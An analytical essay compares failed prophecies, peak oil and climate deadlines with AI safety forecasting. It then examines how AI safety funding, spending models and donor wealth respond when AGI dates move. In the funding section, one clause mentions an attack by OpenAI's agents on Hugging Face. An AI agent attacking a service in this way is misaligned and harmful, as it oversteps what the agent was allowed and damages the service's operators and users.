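The book is about Dorothy Martin, a housewife near Chicago who believed that aliens sent her messages by guiding her hand as she wrote. They told her that a flood would devastate North America on December 21, 1954, and that flying saucers would rescue the believers first. Her most important followers were Charles Laughead, a doctor at Michigan State University's health centre, and his wife Lillian. The three psychologists read about the prophecy in a newspaper and joined the group with several paid observers, all pretending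 to believe.

Neither the saucers nor the flood came. Early on December 21, Martin wrote down a new message that God had called off the flood because the group had spread so much light. Members who had turned most reporters away now telephoned the newspapers themselves. Festinger and his colleagues explained this with *cognitive dissonance*, the discomfort people feel when their beliefs conflict with each other or with what they have seen. Someone who has lost a job over a prophecy can't easily stop believing it, and every new convert makes it seem more likely to be true.

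They expected disappointed believers to recruit harder only under five conditions:

1. The believers hold the belief with deep conviction, and it affects what they do.
2. They have acted on it in ways that are hard to undo.
3. The belief is specific enough for events to refute it clearly.
4. Events do refute it, and the believers recognise this.
5. The believers have support from one another.

### What the researchers' notes reveal

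*Debunking “When Prophecy Fails”* (Kelly, 2025) disputes nearly all of this, using Festinger's newly unsealed papers and UFO magazines of the period. The group had been recruiting for months before the date. In April 1954, Martin claimed that an alien had told her to look for followers. The magazine *Roundhouse* printed Laughead's first announcement that September, although according to *When Prophecy Fails*, none of the fifty or more people who received it published it. Three days before the expected flood, Riecken wrote in his notes that newspaper publicity had led to "a great deal of proselytizing". The group's calls to reporters after the date passed therefore don't show that it began to recruit harder.

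The researchers also helped cause what they reported. Martin's followers treated one of them, Riecken, as a spiritual authority and called him Brother Henry. When the saucers failed to arrive, he mocked Martin's first attempt at an explanation and walked out. Laughead followed him, and Riecken asked for help with his own doubts. Laughead described how much he had given up and said, "I can't afford to doubt." Riecken then went back inside and announced that his doubts had gone. Martin brightened and wrote the message about the cancelled flood. Another observer pretended to receive messages from aliens.

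The group soon broke up. In 1955, Martin told the editor of a UFO magazine that she hadn't really expected the saucers to pick her up physically. She later attracted new followers under another name, but the 24 volumes of teachings they compiled after her death contain no defense of the prophecy or the message that replaced it.

Kelly concludes that every major claim in the book is false and that its authors deliberately misled readers. The evidence about recruiting and interference is strong, and Kelly has put redacted copies of the archival documents online. The members' beliefs are harder to establish. Kelly accepts that they defended the prophecy for up to several days, and found no record that either of the Laugheads formally recanted. Charles Laughead told the same editor that "maybe it was our spirits that were lifted". Kelly treats this as a retreat, but it could just as well be a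 way of saving the prophecy.

The historian Aaron Gulyas, quoted in The Debrief's *Alarm Bells Went Off*, thinks Kelly focuses too narrowly on recruiting, since Martin and the Laugheads became more committed to UFOs in general. He also doubts that the flaws in one study much damage cognitive dissonance theory. *Prophecy and Dissonance* (2009) had already criticised scholars for reducing Festinger's theory to whether believers recruit. Kelly replies that the Laugheads believed in UFOs before they met Martin, so only continued belief in her specific prophecy would count. Both sides can agree that the organisation and the dated prediction disappeared within weeks or months, while the central people and their wider beliefs carried on.

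### Other failed prophecies

Researchers who studied similar groups mostly did not find the burst of recruiting. In 1962, Hardyck and Braden described a Christian sect that had expected a nuclear attack. Of the 135 believers who entered fallout shelters, 103 stayed underground for 42 days. They came out saying God had been testing them, and they made no effort to recruit. Kelly, summarizing this study, writes that their conviction didn't last, but Balch, Farnsworth and Wilkins (1983), in *When the Bombs Drop*, report that the members remained firm in their beliefs.

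Balch and his colleagues observed a failed prophecy firsthand. Leland Jensen, the leader of a small Baha'i sect in Montana, had predicted that a nuclear war would begin at 5:55 p.m. on April 29, 1980. About 150 people in four states planned to go into shelters. Some had moved almost 2,000 miles to be near Jensen, and many had gone into debt to build their shelters. The researchers judged that the sect met all five of Festinger's conditions.

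In the main shelter, 5:55 passed almost without comment. People slipped out through a partly fitted door, and a large group went to a restaurant, where they didn't mention the bombs. Jensen soon set a new date of May 7. Conviction and recruiting both fell, although some members took months to admit how badly the failure had shaken them. Interviews from the first week alone would have suggested that they were coping well.

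Balch and colleagues attribute the reaction more to social circumstances than to individual psychology. Jensen's followers were scattered, and nobody gave them a shared explanation for several days. Martin's followers were together in one house, where a supposed emissary urged them on, and they had an explanation before dawn.

Scholars still disagree about how often such groups survive. Melton argues in *Spiritualization and Reaffirmation* (1985) that they usually do, because a prediction is only one part of a larger system of beliefs and friendships. Members tend to decide that the event happened invisibly. One international network of mediums expected some kind of visible atomic event by Christmas 1967. When nothing happened, a member said that the world was undergoing a great release of spiritual energy, which people had wrongly expected to see.

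In *Failed Prophecies Are Fatal* (2025), Kelly argues that the most common outcome of a failed prophecy is that the group dies out. Researchers find surviving groups more easily than defunct ones, so their case collections overrepresent survivors. Of five groups that Melton counted as survivors, Kelly found that two had broken up immediately, one had lost many members, and nobody could verify the fate of another. Kelly also found that groups did better if they had based the prophecy on a widely accepted authority, such as the Bible, rather than on one person's revelations.

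The Jehovah's Witnesses have lasted for well over a century, even though two studies that Kelly cites found that failed predictions reduced their recruiting. *How Prophecy Succeeds* (2010) divides the history of their calculations about the last days into four periods, including a change to a new chronological system in 1935.

There is little reason to expect a missed date to make a group recruit harder. A group may well survive if its members have other reasons to stay together, but nobody has a reliable estimate of how often this happens.

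### Peak oil

The peak oil movement is a better comparison for people who forecast from data than a sect that relies on messages from aliens. Its members expected world oil production to peak and then decline, with severe economic consequences. They had a respectable method, which the geologist M. King Hubbert had used in 1956 to predict that American production would peak between 1965 and 1970. It peaked in 1970 and didn't pass that level again for almost half a century.

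In 1998, Colin Campbell and Jean Laherrère predicted in *Scientific American* that world production of conventional oil would begin to fall within about ten years. Kenneth Deffeyes, a geologist who had worked with Hubbert, named Thanksgiving Day 2005 as the date of the peak, partly as a joke. Campbell founded the Association for the Study of Peak Oil and Gas, and in 2005 engineers, academics and amateurs began publishing analysis on a website called The Oil Drum. The same year, Robert Hirsch and colleagues warned in a report for the US Department of Energy that a crash programme would need to start about twenty years before the peak to avoid a shortage, which meant it was already too late if the forecasts were right.

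For his 2015 book *Peak Oil*, Matthew Schneider-Mayerson surveyed more than 1,500 people who believed the peak oil forecast. Most were on the political left, but many responded to the forecast by preparing themselves and their households for a collapse, and put little effort into political action. They seem to have seen politics as pointless because they believed the date was near and unavoidable.

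Then companies learned to extract oil from shale cheaply enough to sell it. American crude production rose from about 5 million barrels a day in 2008 to more than 13 million in 2024, and world production also grew. The Oil Drum stopped publishing in 2013, citing a shortage of new articles and fewer contributors. The association's international conferences gradually stopped around the same time.

Other parts of the movement lasted longer. The Oil Drum's archive remained online. Energy Bulletin, another site that had followed peak oil, became Resilience.org and broadened its subject to how communities can cope with environmental and economic trouble. Nate Hagens, one of The Oil Drum's editors, now hosts a podcast about energy and the limits of economic growth. Petroleum engineers still fit decline curves to the output of wells, as they did before the movement existed. Debate has largely shifted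 from when oil production will peak to when demand will.

Some of the forecasters could also claim to have been right, because the International Energy Agency said in 2010 that production of conventional crude oil had probably peaked in 2006. But people who had filled their cellars with food were expecting the end of cheap energy, and a plateau in one category of oil was a much smaller event. The forecasters had been roughly right about the geology of conventional crude, but they underestimated what higher prices and new technology would do.

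### Climate deadlines

In October 2018, the UN's Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) reported that limiting global warming to 1.5°C with little or no overshoot would require annual carbon dioxide emissions to fall by about 45% from their 2010 level by 2030 and reach net zero around 2050. Newspapers and campaigners turned this into a warning that the world had "12 years" to prevent a catastrophe, which treated the 2030 target for cutting emissions as a forecast date for disaster. AI safety programmes tend to do the reverse and treat the date in a forecast as a target.

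In *Why Setting a Climate Deadline Is Dangerous* (2019), Asayama and colleagues warned that if 2030 arrived without an obvious catastrophe, people might become cynical about later warnings. They also warned that if governments came to think the 2030 deadline was impossible to meet, they might try rash emergency measures, such as reflecting sunlight away from the Earth. They called on the IPCC to challenge the deadline openly. Myles Allen, a lead author of the IPCC report, had already asked protesters to stop saying that something globally bad would happen in 2030.

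A defender of deadlines can accept both points. Carbon dioxide accumulates, so each year of high emissions uses up part of a limited budget, and governments without a date can always postpone cuts. It makes sense to set a date for cutting emissions even if missing it brings no sudden disaster, as long as people say which kind of date it is.

The 1.5°C limit is now close. The year 2024 was the first calendar year more than 1.5°C warmer than the late nineteenth century, but the limit refers to a long-term average, so a single hot year doesn't break it. In 2025, climate scientists estimated that the remaining carbon budget for an even chance of staying below 1.5°C would last about three years at current emissions.

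Many researchers responded by studying "overshoot", meaning how far and for how long temperatures will exceed the limit, and whether people can bring them back down. In 2024, Schleussner and colleagues warned that some damage, such as rising seas, would continue even if temperatures later fell. The limit has not changed, but people increasingly treat it as a level to return to rather than one never to exceed.

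Climate research can survive a missed 1.5°C limit fairly easily because every further tenth of a degree does more harm, and most of its questions never depended on that limit. Some AI safety work is similar, since better monitoring is useful whenever it comes. Research meant to prevent a single irreversible loss of control is more like the peak oil warnings, because most of its audience will judge it by whether the disaster seems to be coming.

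### Whether the comparison fits AI safety

Critics often compare people who expect AGI soon with a doomsday movement. They argue that people in AI safety expect an event that will transform or destroy the world within years, have changed careers, moved cities and given away money because of it, and have many friends who expect it too. Similar groups kept their beliefs after the date passed. The critics conclude that belief in near-term AGI probably comes more from commitment and social ties than from evidence, and that a missed date won't change it. *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble*, a forum post from about December 2025 addressed to effective altruists, suggests that such end-of-an-age beliefs have proved correct "0.00%" of the time.

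The social part of this argument has some support. In their 2024 ethnography of the field, Ahmed and colleagues argue that building the community and producing its knowledge reinforce each other. A student might, for example, meet the case for near AGI on a forum, take career advice from people who accept it, and then enter a contest whose judges also accept it. The student would never need to persuade anyone who started out doubtful. This doesn't make the case wrong, but many of the people who agree with it may not have judged it independently.

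Kelly's research weakened the claim that earlier groups kept their beliefs, since the most famous of those groups broke up. AI forecasts also fit Festinger's five conditions poorly. Many people in the field have strong convictions, commitments that are hard to undo and like-minded friends. But if a forecaster gives AGI a 50% chance by 2030, its absence at the end of 2030 would not clearly refute the forecast. People may also disagree about whether AGI has arrived, because definitions of it vary.

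Jensen named an exact minute, so by six o'clock his followers knew he was wrong. It is more honest for forecasters to state a probability than to claim certainty, but doing so also makes a belief easier to keep after the expected date passes.

Two other differences count more clearly in the forecasters' favour. In 2025 *AI 2027* publicly moved its dates later, and in 2026 it moved them earlier. A group that only wanted to protect a prophecy would have had little reason to bring the date closer again. People can also measure AI progress along the way. These measurements may be a poor guide to AGI, but they could have shown no progress, and outsiders can repeat many of them. Martin's followers had nothing comparable to check in November 1954.

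The "0.00%" could never include a correct prediction of human extinction, because nobody would be left to record it. Even for lesser disasters, the record of religious prophecies is very weak evidence about a forecast based on computing power and test scores. The comparison is more useful for predicting how people in AI safety will behave if they turn out to be wrong.

### New dates, same reasons

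A close-knit community could state probabilities, publish its revisions and still never reconsider why it expects AGI soon. The sociologist Joseph Zygmunt, whose work Melton describes, identified three ways in which religious groups respond to a failed prophecy. They say they got the date wrong and set another, blame some force that interfered, or say the prophecy came true, at least in part, in a way outsiders can't see. The forum post on the AI bubble warns that effective altruists may respond in very similar ways, though its examples come from technology.

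The post's example of setting a new date is Elon Musk, who has said about seven times since 2018 that Tesla's cars would drive themselves within roughly a year. The post also predicts that if AI stalls, some people will blame interference, saying that safety measures held it back. This explanation could be true, since companies did pause some work in 2026.

The post's example of the third response is a forecast by Amodei. In March 2025, he predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within about six months. When September came, he said that this was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and some companies it worked with, and later explained that he meant many teams, not all of them. In *When AI Builds Itself* (June 2026), Anthropic put Claude's share of the code it merged in May 2026 at over 80%. If the share was below 90%, the company as a whole still hadn't reached the predicted figure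 eight months after the date. But it had come much closer than the forum post suggested. Amodei's defence was too generous to his forecast, though the critic was also too quick to treat the failure as evidence that the whole trend was imaginary.

The post accepts that moving a date is not wrong in itself, and that it is hard to say when a series of sensible adjustments becomes the same mistake repeated. It recommends treating repeated delays as a reason to rethink the case from the beginning. It also jokes that the Metaculus forecast for AGI, which slipped from 2030 to 2033 during 2025, would reach 2057 by the time 2033 arrived if it kept slipping at that rate. By late July 2026 the slipping had stopped, and the forecast stood at October 2032.

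New reasons aren't necessarily better, as the Jehovah's Witnesses' change of chronology in 1935 shows. A group can replace every step of a calculation and still conclude that the end is near. It is a better sign when people drop a reason because evidence counts against it, and then change their conclusion by as much as it had depended on that reason. This is easier to see if forecasters write down beforehand which results would weaken their case. For example, they could say they will move their dates later if AI's ability to do real research stays flat for a year while its test scores rise.

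A commenter on the post replied that safety work doesn't depend on AGI being likely soon, because even a 10% chance this decade would justify the few hundred people and few hundred million dollars a year that effective altruists devote to it. The critics point to a survey in which 76% of AI researchers thought it unlikely or very unlikely that scaling up current approaches would lead to AGI. Commenters disagreed about whether "unlikely" meant more or less than 10%.

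The reply is a good defence against anyone who wants to close the field because one median date has passed. But if nobody lowers the 10% as the years pass, the same reply could be used to defend the field after every later date too. Other commenters add that the calculation has to include what the money could do elsewhere, such as reducing the risk of nuclear war, and the chance that some safety work does harm. One points out that people have supported both a future AI developer and campaigns to pause AI altogether, and that it is unlikely that both were good ideas.

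Outside checks would help show whether a community is revising its reasons, but they appear to be rare. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* includes a pilot review of ten alignment papers. Nine discussed their limitations or the remaining risks in some detail, but none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external team's attempt to break its main result. Only one person coded the papers, and with a sample this small, the true share of papers citing such a check could be as high as 28%. The papers also weren't about forecasts. Still, the pattern is consistent with the worry that researchers can admit they may be wrong without anyone outside their circle checking.

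### What people expect from an AI slump

No widely expected AGI date has passed since AI safety became a sizeable field. Claims about a slump by people in and around the field are therefore predictions, and the evidence from other movements is only suggestive.

Kokotajlo expected "a bit of an AI winter" if AI hadn't transformed the economy by about 2030, because growth in training spending would have to slow. He estimated that the largest training run cost around $5 million in 2020 and that spending grew about 300-fold over the next five years. Another five years at that rate would bring the cost of a single run to $500 billion, which he thought technology companies couldn't afford. He expected much of the remaining probability of AGI to be spread over a long period after the slowdown.

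Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, expects that a crash in AI shares would make people who had warned loudly about AI "look pretty dumb for a while". He thinks new policies would be harder to pass for some years because the issue would seem less urgent. Some donors would also have less to give because they hold shares in AI companies. Others fear that companies opposed to regulation would use each failed prediction to discredit the whole field. Extra time would normally help safety research, but the field might get it just when fewer people were willing to listen. Meanwhile, companies founded to build AGI would probably keep trying.

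Two small examples show how a failed prophecy can hurt the credibility of people associated with it. A popular Detroit medium had warned against attaching importance to any particular date for the flood. After December 1954, she excluded one of the covert observers from a séance because of the observer's ties to the Laugheads. She evidently didn't want someone else's date to hurt her own reputation. In Montana, Jensen's followers had set up a group to improve the town's fallout shelters and teach people about radiation. They kept their connection with him secret, and when the local newspaper revealed it, the group disbanded for lack of public support. People no longer wanted its advice about shelters, though that advice could have been sound whatever happened on April 29.

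AI safety researchers could lose an audience in the same way for work that is useful at any date, such as security at AI companies or tests of models already on sale. One proposal to reduce this risk is for funders to keep a modest share of their money in a wide range of ideas, so that the field can change direction quickly. Another, from a commenter who supports the current priorities, is for people in the field to talk as they did before ChatGPT, when they were more comfortable stressing their uncertainty while still defending the expected value of the work. According to the forum post, it would be better for people to re-examine the case for near AGI before any crash, but most probably won't.

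## Funding before and after a date moves

When a forecast date moves, researchers can continue the same work only if someone keeps paying them. One couple, Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, funds much of the AI safety research done outside the AI companies. Most of this money passes through Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until late 2025.

### Who pays

According to Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), the funder committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and building up the field in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and was on track for more than $1 billion in 2026. It committed $352 million in August 2026 alone.

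The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest for people seeking grants, has figures for the other donors:

| Funder | Where the money comes from | 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | mainly Moskovitz and Tuna | $351–400 million | about $1 billion |
| Longview Philanthropy | large donors it advises | $60 million | $350 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype | $35 million | $30 million |
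| Macroscopic | a Swiss nonprofit that also invests | $30 million | $100 million |
| Schmidt Sciences | Eric and Wendy Schmidt | $10 million | $20 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | its shares in OpenAI | none | $250 million |

Including a few smaller funds, the bulletin's figures add up to about $550 million for 2025 and nearly $1.8 billion for 2026. These totals are rough because funders give to each other, so some money is counted twice, and because many figures are guesses. Longview's $350 million, for example, is double what it moved in the first half of the year. The bulletin puts Coefficient's 2025 total at $400 million, about $50 million more than Coefficient's own figure, probably because the two counts include different programmes.

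The 2026 total also includes commitments that will be spent over several years, such as more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, which helped investigate the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress. If Coefficient stopped making grants tomorrow, many of its grantees could keep operating until 2028.

AI companies fund their own safety research, but they don't publish totals that outsiders can compare. They also give some money to outside groups. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* lists a fund backed by the Frontier Model Forum, the companies' industry body, among FAR.AI's main supporters in 2025.

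Governments contribute less than one might expect. The UK's AI Security Institute launched a £15 million fund for alignment research in July 2025. Coefficient's largest AI safety grant, to a new organisation called Resolution, is $160 million. Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, said that government institutes have struggled to keep their staff (Smith, 2026, *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*).

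### Whether funders follow a date

Coefficient has come closest to tying its spending to a date. It says it is hurrying because "transformative AI may arrive soon, and the world isn't ready for it", and because it expects many new donors and wants organisations to have grown enough by then to use the money well. The head of its AI and biosecurity grantmaking has moved their own estimate earlier, but says that "most of our work is worth doing even under long timelines".

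Coefficient also has a team that looks for projects that would be especially helpful if transformative AI comes soon (Coefficient Giving, *Claire Zabel*). Its other AI teams hedge across different dates. Coefficient has not published a rule for how much to spend under a given timeline.

Coefficient's giving in other fields helps show how much the date matters. In November 2026, *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell's Recommendations for 2027–2028* (Reid, 2026) announced a similar acceleration in global health, mostly for malaria. The reasons were again that more donors are coming and that charities need time to grow, and that Moskovitz and Tuna have long wanted to give faster. None of these reasons involves an AI date, so Coefficient would probably be spending more on AI safety even if its forecasts hadn't changed. But its AI safety commitments are set to nearly triple in 2026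 while its total giving roughly doubles, so the date may have had some effect.

The date has more clearly changed how Coefficient finds projects. In May 2026, a grantmaker there wrote in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* that as timelines shortened, the staff had put more effort into identifying gaps and recruiting founders to fill them. This work takes far more staff time per dollar than answering applications, and they had to close one open call for proposals to do it.

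Grant lengths show no such connection. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* for AI governance offered funding for one to two years, and the recent large grants run for two or three. Coefficient doesn't cite AGI as a reason for these lengths. A team with a ten-year project would need several renewals under any forecast.

The OpenAI Foundation controls a company that expects superintelligence soon, but it has set no timetable for spending most of its money. In March 2026, when its stake in the company was worth about $130 billion, it promised at least $1 billion in grants that year, according to Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026). That is under 1% of the stake, and only part of it is for AI safety. WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026) reports that an earlier promise of $25 billion came without a time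 frame. The essay *$1 billion is not enough* argues that the foundation should move much faster, since an ordinary endowment of its size would have to pay out over $7 billion a year. A new foundation with few staff could reasonably take a year or two to reach that level, though this becomes a weaker justification each year.

In 2025, several prominent forecasts of when AGI will arrive moved later by two or three years. No funder appears to have said publicly that it cut or delayed grants as a result, and grant totals rose. Coefficient's and Longview's both more than doubled. This is a weak test of what funders would do if AGI came to seem twenty years further away, because the changes in forecasts were small and many forecasters reversed them in 2026.

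### Spending now or saving

A funder who expects AGI soon has little reason to save. One who expects it later can invest the money and pay for more research eventually, but risks AGI arriving before the money is spent. *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) models this choice using a single fund that holds all the money set aside for AI risk. Each year the fund spends some on research and some on influencing how people develop AI, and invests the rest.

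The model has around 40 inputs. Cook supplied the estimates, and says he spent at least five minutes on each, "sometimes no more". These matter most here:

- *Timeline.* The user gives two dates with probabilities, and the model fits a curve through them.
- *Return on savings.* The fund grows by 20% a year at first, as money in the effective altruism movement had done, and later by 8.5%.
- *Diminishing returns.* Doubling a year's research spending produces only 1.23 times as much new research.
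- *Decay.* Research loses about 3% of its usefulness a year, so half is gone after 23 years. Influence halves in under three.

If M is the fund's money, R the stock of useful research and x the amount spent on research in a year, then, leaving influence aside:

- M changes by rM − x a year, where r is the return on savings.
- R changes by x^0.3 − 0.03R a year.
- If AGI arrives when the stock is R, the chance that it goes well is 1 / (1 + e^(−l(R − R₀))).

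R₀ is the amount of research that gives an even chance of success, and is larger for harder problems. As research increases, the chance of success follows an S-shaped curve, rising slowly at first, then steeply, then slowly again. The constant l determines how steep the curve is around R₀. The computer searches for the spending plan with the highest average chance of success, weighting each year by the probability that AGI arrives in it and slightly discounting later years.

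Because of diminishing returns, a fund gets less research for its money when it spends faster. Spending $300 million in one year produces 1.39 times as much research as spending $100 million, while spreading the $300 million evenly over three years produces three times as much, before accounting for decay. A fund with a near date therefore does best to spend heavily every year until then rather than all at once.

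Cook and Corlouer's best plans spent these shares of the fund each year, on average, from 2022 to 2030:

| Difficulty of making AGI go well | Median date 2030 | Median date 2040 | Median date 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% | 18% | 15% |
| Medium | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| Hard | 35% | 8% | 5–6.5% |

They thought funders were spending at most 3%. Every figure in the table is higher, so on these inputs funders were spending too slowly, whichever date they believed.

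The date matters most when the problem is hard. With a median of 2050, the fund can save until it has enough money to reach the steep part of the curve, but if the median is 2030, it has no time to save and has to try immediately.

In a follow-up, *How important are accurate AI timelines*, Cook calculated that a funder gains more from adjusting its spending when the expected date moves closer than when it moves further away. A funder that went from near certainty of a medium timeline to near certainty of a short one would do 40% better by changing its spending to match than by keeping to its old plan. For a funder that moved from short to medium, the gain would be 20%.

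#### Objections to the model

Cook and Corlouer think the biggest weakness of their analysis is that it leaves out research funded by others. If universities and companies will do most of the work by 2050, the fund's own plan for reaching 2050 matters much less. Cook and Corlouer also assumed that spending can't delay AGI, although much policy funding is now meant to delay it.

A single fund with $1 billion to spend may also lack the staff to spend it. The Coefficient grantmaker wrote that a new colleague could give out more than $30 million in their first year, and that without one the money would usually sit in an account for another year. A commenter answered that he could immediately name five organisations able to use another $10 million. The grantmaker replied that some groups want more independence from Coefficient, some could use the money but not well enough to justify it, and others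 are waiting for someone with time to assess them. The wait for assessment supports the claim about staff and Forethought's view that funders, unlike experienced researchers, would struggle to use their resources well by 2027.

The decay rate of 3% a year may be too optimistic. It implies that 43% of the research done in 2022 would still be useful in 2050, but Cook's own guess for research on the language models of 2022 was 1–30%. Faster decay would make early spending less valuable to anyone who expects a late date, especially spending on methods that fit only today's systems.

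One reader of *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* on the Effective Altruism Forum thought its 2% yearly discount, mainly for catastrophes unrelated to AI, was far too high. The reader was also surprised that the fastest spending came after the most likely date for AGI, and wondered whether this was a reason to reject the whole model. Spending fastest after that date can make sense if the fund is growing faster than the probability of AGI is falling, but few donors would plan that way.

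*How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* uses a different model and finds a much lower best spending rate, never above 5% a year even with an aggressive timeline. In that model, money left over after AGI still has value, while in Cook and Corlouer's it has none, which probably explains some of the difference. In both models, the best spending rate is higher when AGI is near, but the results differ too much for a funder to get a specific percentage from them.

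### A later date, a failed donor and a fall in AI shares

Suppose a fund has $10 billion, expects AGI around 2030 and follows Cook and Corlouer's rate for a problem of medium difficulty. It spends 30% a year, or $3 billion. If its median forecast moves to 2040, the rate falls to 12%, or $1.2 billion. Grantees receive much less each year, but the unspent money stays in the fund for later research.

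If a donor who supplied half of the fund goes bankrupt and the date stays the same, spending falls to $1.5 billion and the missing half never comes back. If instead a collapse in AI shares halves the fund while the date moves to 2040, spending falls to $600 million, a fifth of what it was. (A poorer fund should also adjust its rate, which this example ignores.)

Of these cases, only the failure of a donor has already happened in AI safety. FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange, filed for bankruptcy on November 11, 2022. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had set up the FTX Future Fund that February, and by September the fund had committed about $160 million to AI safety and other causes. The fund's staff resigned the day before the bankruptcy and warned that the fund would probably be unable to honour many of its grants.

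Some groups also had to give back money. Effective Ventures, which housed several effective altruist organisations, later agreed to pay FTX's creditors about $26.8 million.

OpenAI released ChatGPT less than three weeks later, and many people then moved their AGI forecasts earlier. Anyone who judged the urgency of AI safety by the number of grants that winter would have thought it was falling when it was rising.

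Cook and Corlouer published their model 18 days before the bankruptcy. Their estimate of the movement's wealth, $32.3 billion, included $17 billion that belonged to Bankman-Fried. By their figures, halving the starting fund lowers the discounted chance of success by about a third, from about 0.32 to 0.22. The chance falls by less than half because each additional dollar spent does less good than the one before.

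#### Why shares and dates may move together

Unlike a bankruptcy, a fall in AI share prices can have the same cause as a change in AGI forecasts. If AI stopped improving for two years, investors would expect less profit and forecasters would expect AGI later. Donors whose wealth is in AI companies would then have less to give just when slow research had more time to produce results.

So far the field's main donors have been partly protected from a crash in AI shares. Forbes India's *Change agents* put Moskovitz's fortune at about $11 billion in late 2025, with roughly another $10 billion in the couple's foundation. Their stake in Anthropic was worth an estimated $500 million. That stake has probably grown several times over since then, and a crash would hit other technology shares too, but the donors don't depend on one AI company. Coefficient has also promised future equity from its AI and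 biosecurity investments to a charity that buys mosquito nets, according to Against Malaria Foundation's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026), so some of the loss in a crash would fall on malaria prevention.

The expected new money is much more exposed. Berger estimated that if Anthropic and OpenAI both listed their shares, the new wealth could add around $40 billion a year to American philanthropy across all causes. Stan concluded in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (2026) that independent scrutiny of AI companies was coming to depend on their valuations. Anthropic listed on November 19, 2026. The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026) put its seven founders' combined stake of about 10% at roughly $150 billion. Amodei wrote in January 2026 that the founders had pledged to give away 80% of their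 wealth.

That wealth can change quickly. In early October 2026, prospective investors valued Anthropic at up to $2 trillion. By the second week of November, after a briefing on its finances and a 6.4% one-day fall in the Nasdaq 100, they were discussing a valuation of $1.2–1.3 trillion. The founders' stake had lost at least $70 billion on paper in about five weeks. WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) quoted an analyst who blamed the wider fall in AI shares on fears of a bubble and doubts about whether the investment would be profitable.

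The fall in the Nasdaq 100 came on November 5, the same day METR reported that the pace of progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled. Within a week the AI Futures Project had moved its AGI dates earlier. Share prices had fallen while AGI dates moved closer, the opposite of what a simple theory predicts. Investors can sell for reasons unrelated to AGI, such as companies borrowing too much or cutting their prices. Companies could also earn a great deal from AI that never becomes AGI. Safety research could still lose funding at the same time as AGI dates move later, but nobody knows how closely the two are linked.

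*How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble* says flatly that a crash would not make funding dry up. That was reasonable in December 2025, when most grants came from Moskovitz and Tuna, but it will be less reasonable if organisations expand because they expect money from Anthropic's shares.

One argument for donors keeping those shares is that, if AGI is near, the shares will probably be worth most in the years when safety research needs money most urgently. But a donor who keeps them for this reason accepts having less money if AGI comes later. A foundation that wants to support twelve-year projects could sell enough shares now to pay for them and keep the rest.

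### MIRI's reserves

An organisation that expects a near date might stop saving and spend what it has, but MIRI's stated policy is more cautious. It generally tries to keep at least two years of reserves, even though it thinks extinction is extremely likely unless governments stop frontier AI research. It had gone five years without a formal fundraiser, but it expected to end 2024 with $16 million, enough for just over two years.

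It had avoided fundraising because donors gave generously in 2020 and 2021 and it then did less research. Its spending fell from $7.7 million in 2020 to $5.4 million in 2022. It planned a fundraiser for 2024 but cancelled it when costs were lower than forecast and its shares and bonds did well. For 2025 it expected to spend $6.5–7 million as it hired for communications and governance.

Without new donations or investment gains, that would have left about $9 million at the end of 2025, or roughly sixteen months of spending. MIRI held its first fundraiser in six years that December, with a target of $6 million, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund agreed to match the first $1.6 million. An organisation deliberately spending its last money before AGI would have had less reason to hold a fundraiser.

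In 2023, the median date MIRI's researchers gave was about 2032, so even two full years of reserves would have run out well before then. MIRI's main financial worry was that it had changed its purpose and didn't know how many of the people who had funded its alignment research in 2019 would also fund a campaign to stop AI.

The couple described in *Donating 80% while it still counts* had given away half their income since 2014. In 2025 they drew on their savings to give 81% because donating seemed "very urgent", though their net worth still rose.

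### Coronavirus research after SARS

AI safety has not yet had a long fall in funding after a danger seemed to recede, but coronavirus research has. SARS, a severe pneumonia caused by a coronavirus, infected about 8,100 people and killed 774 before health workers contained it in July 2003. Virologists warned that a related virus could spread from animals to people again, but they couldn't say when.

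The advocacy group Public Citizen calculated in February 2020 that the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) had spent nearly $700 million on coronavirus research since SARS, or roughly $40 million a year. In *NIH funding for vaccine readiness before the COVID-19 pandemic* (2021), Kiszewski and colleagues found that the NIH had not sustained its funding for published vaccine research on coronaviruses or several other specific threats, although it put $17.2 billion into published research on ten general vaccine technologies from 2000 to 2019. The funding for specific threats followed a pattern similar to that of US fusion budgets, which shrank after the oil crises of the 1970s.

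Several SARS vaccines went no further than early human trials. The Chinese company Sinovac tested one on 36 volunteers in 2004, and the NIH tested another on ten soon afterwards. Both seemed safe and produced an immune response. More money alone could not have taken them further, because nobody was catching SARS any more, so a large trial could not have shown that a vaccine prevented it.

The experience of a Houston team led by Peter Hotez and Maria Elena Bottazzi is a clearer case of lost funding. They used an NIH grant of about $6 million to develop a vaccine from part of the spike protein, which the SARS virus uses to enter cells. By 2016 they had manufactured a batch suitable for a first human safety trial, but they could not find anyone to pay for the trial, and the vaccine stayed in a freezer. Hotez described this to a US congressional committee in March 2020, when the new coronavirus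 was already spreading in the United States.

Much of the earlier work turned out to be useful that year:

- In 2003 researchers had identified the protein on human cells that the SARS virus attaches to. Within weeks of the new outbreak, others showed that the new virus used the same one.
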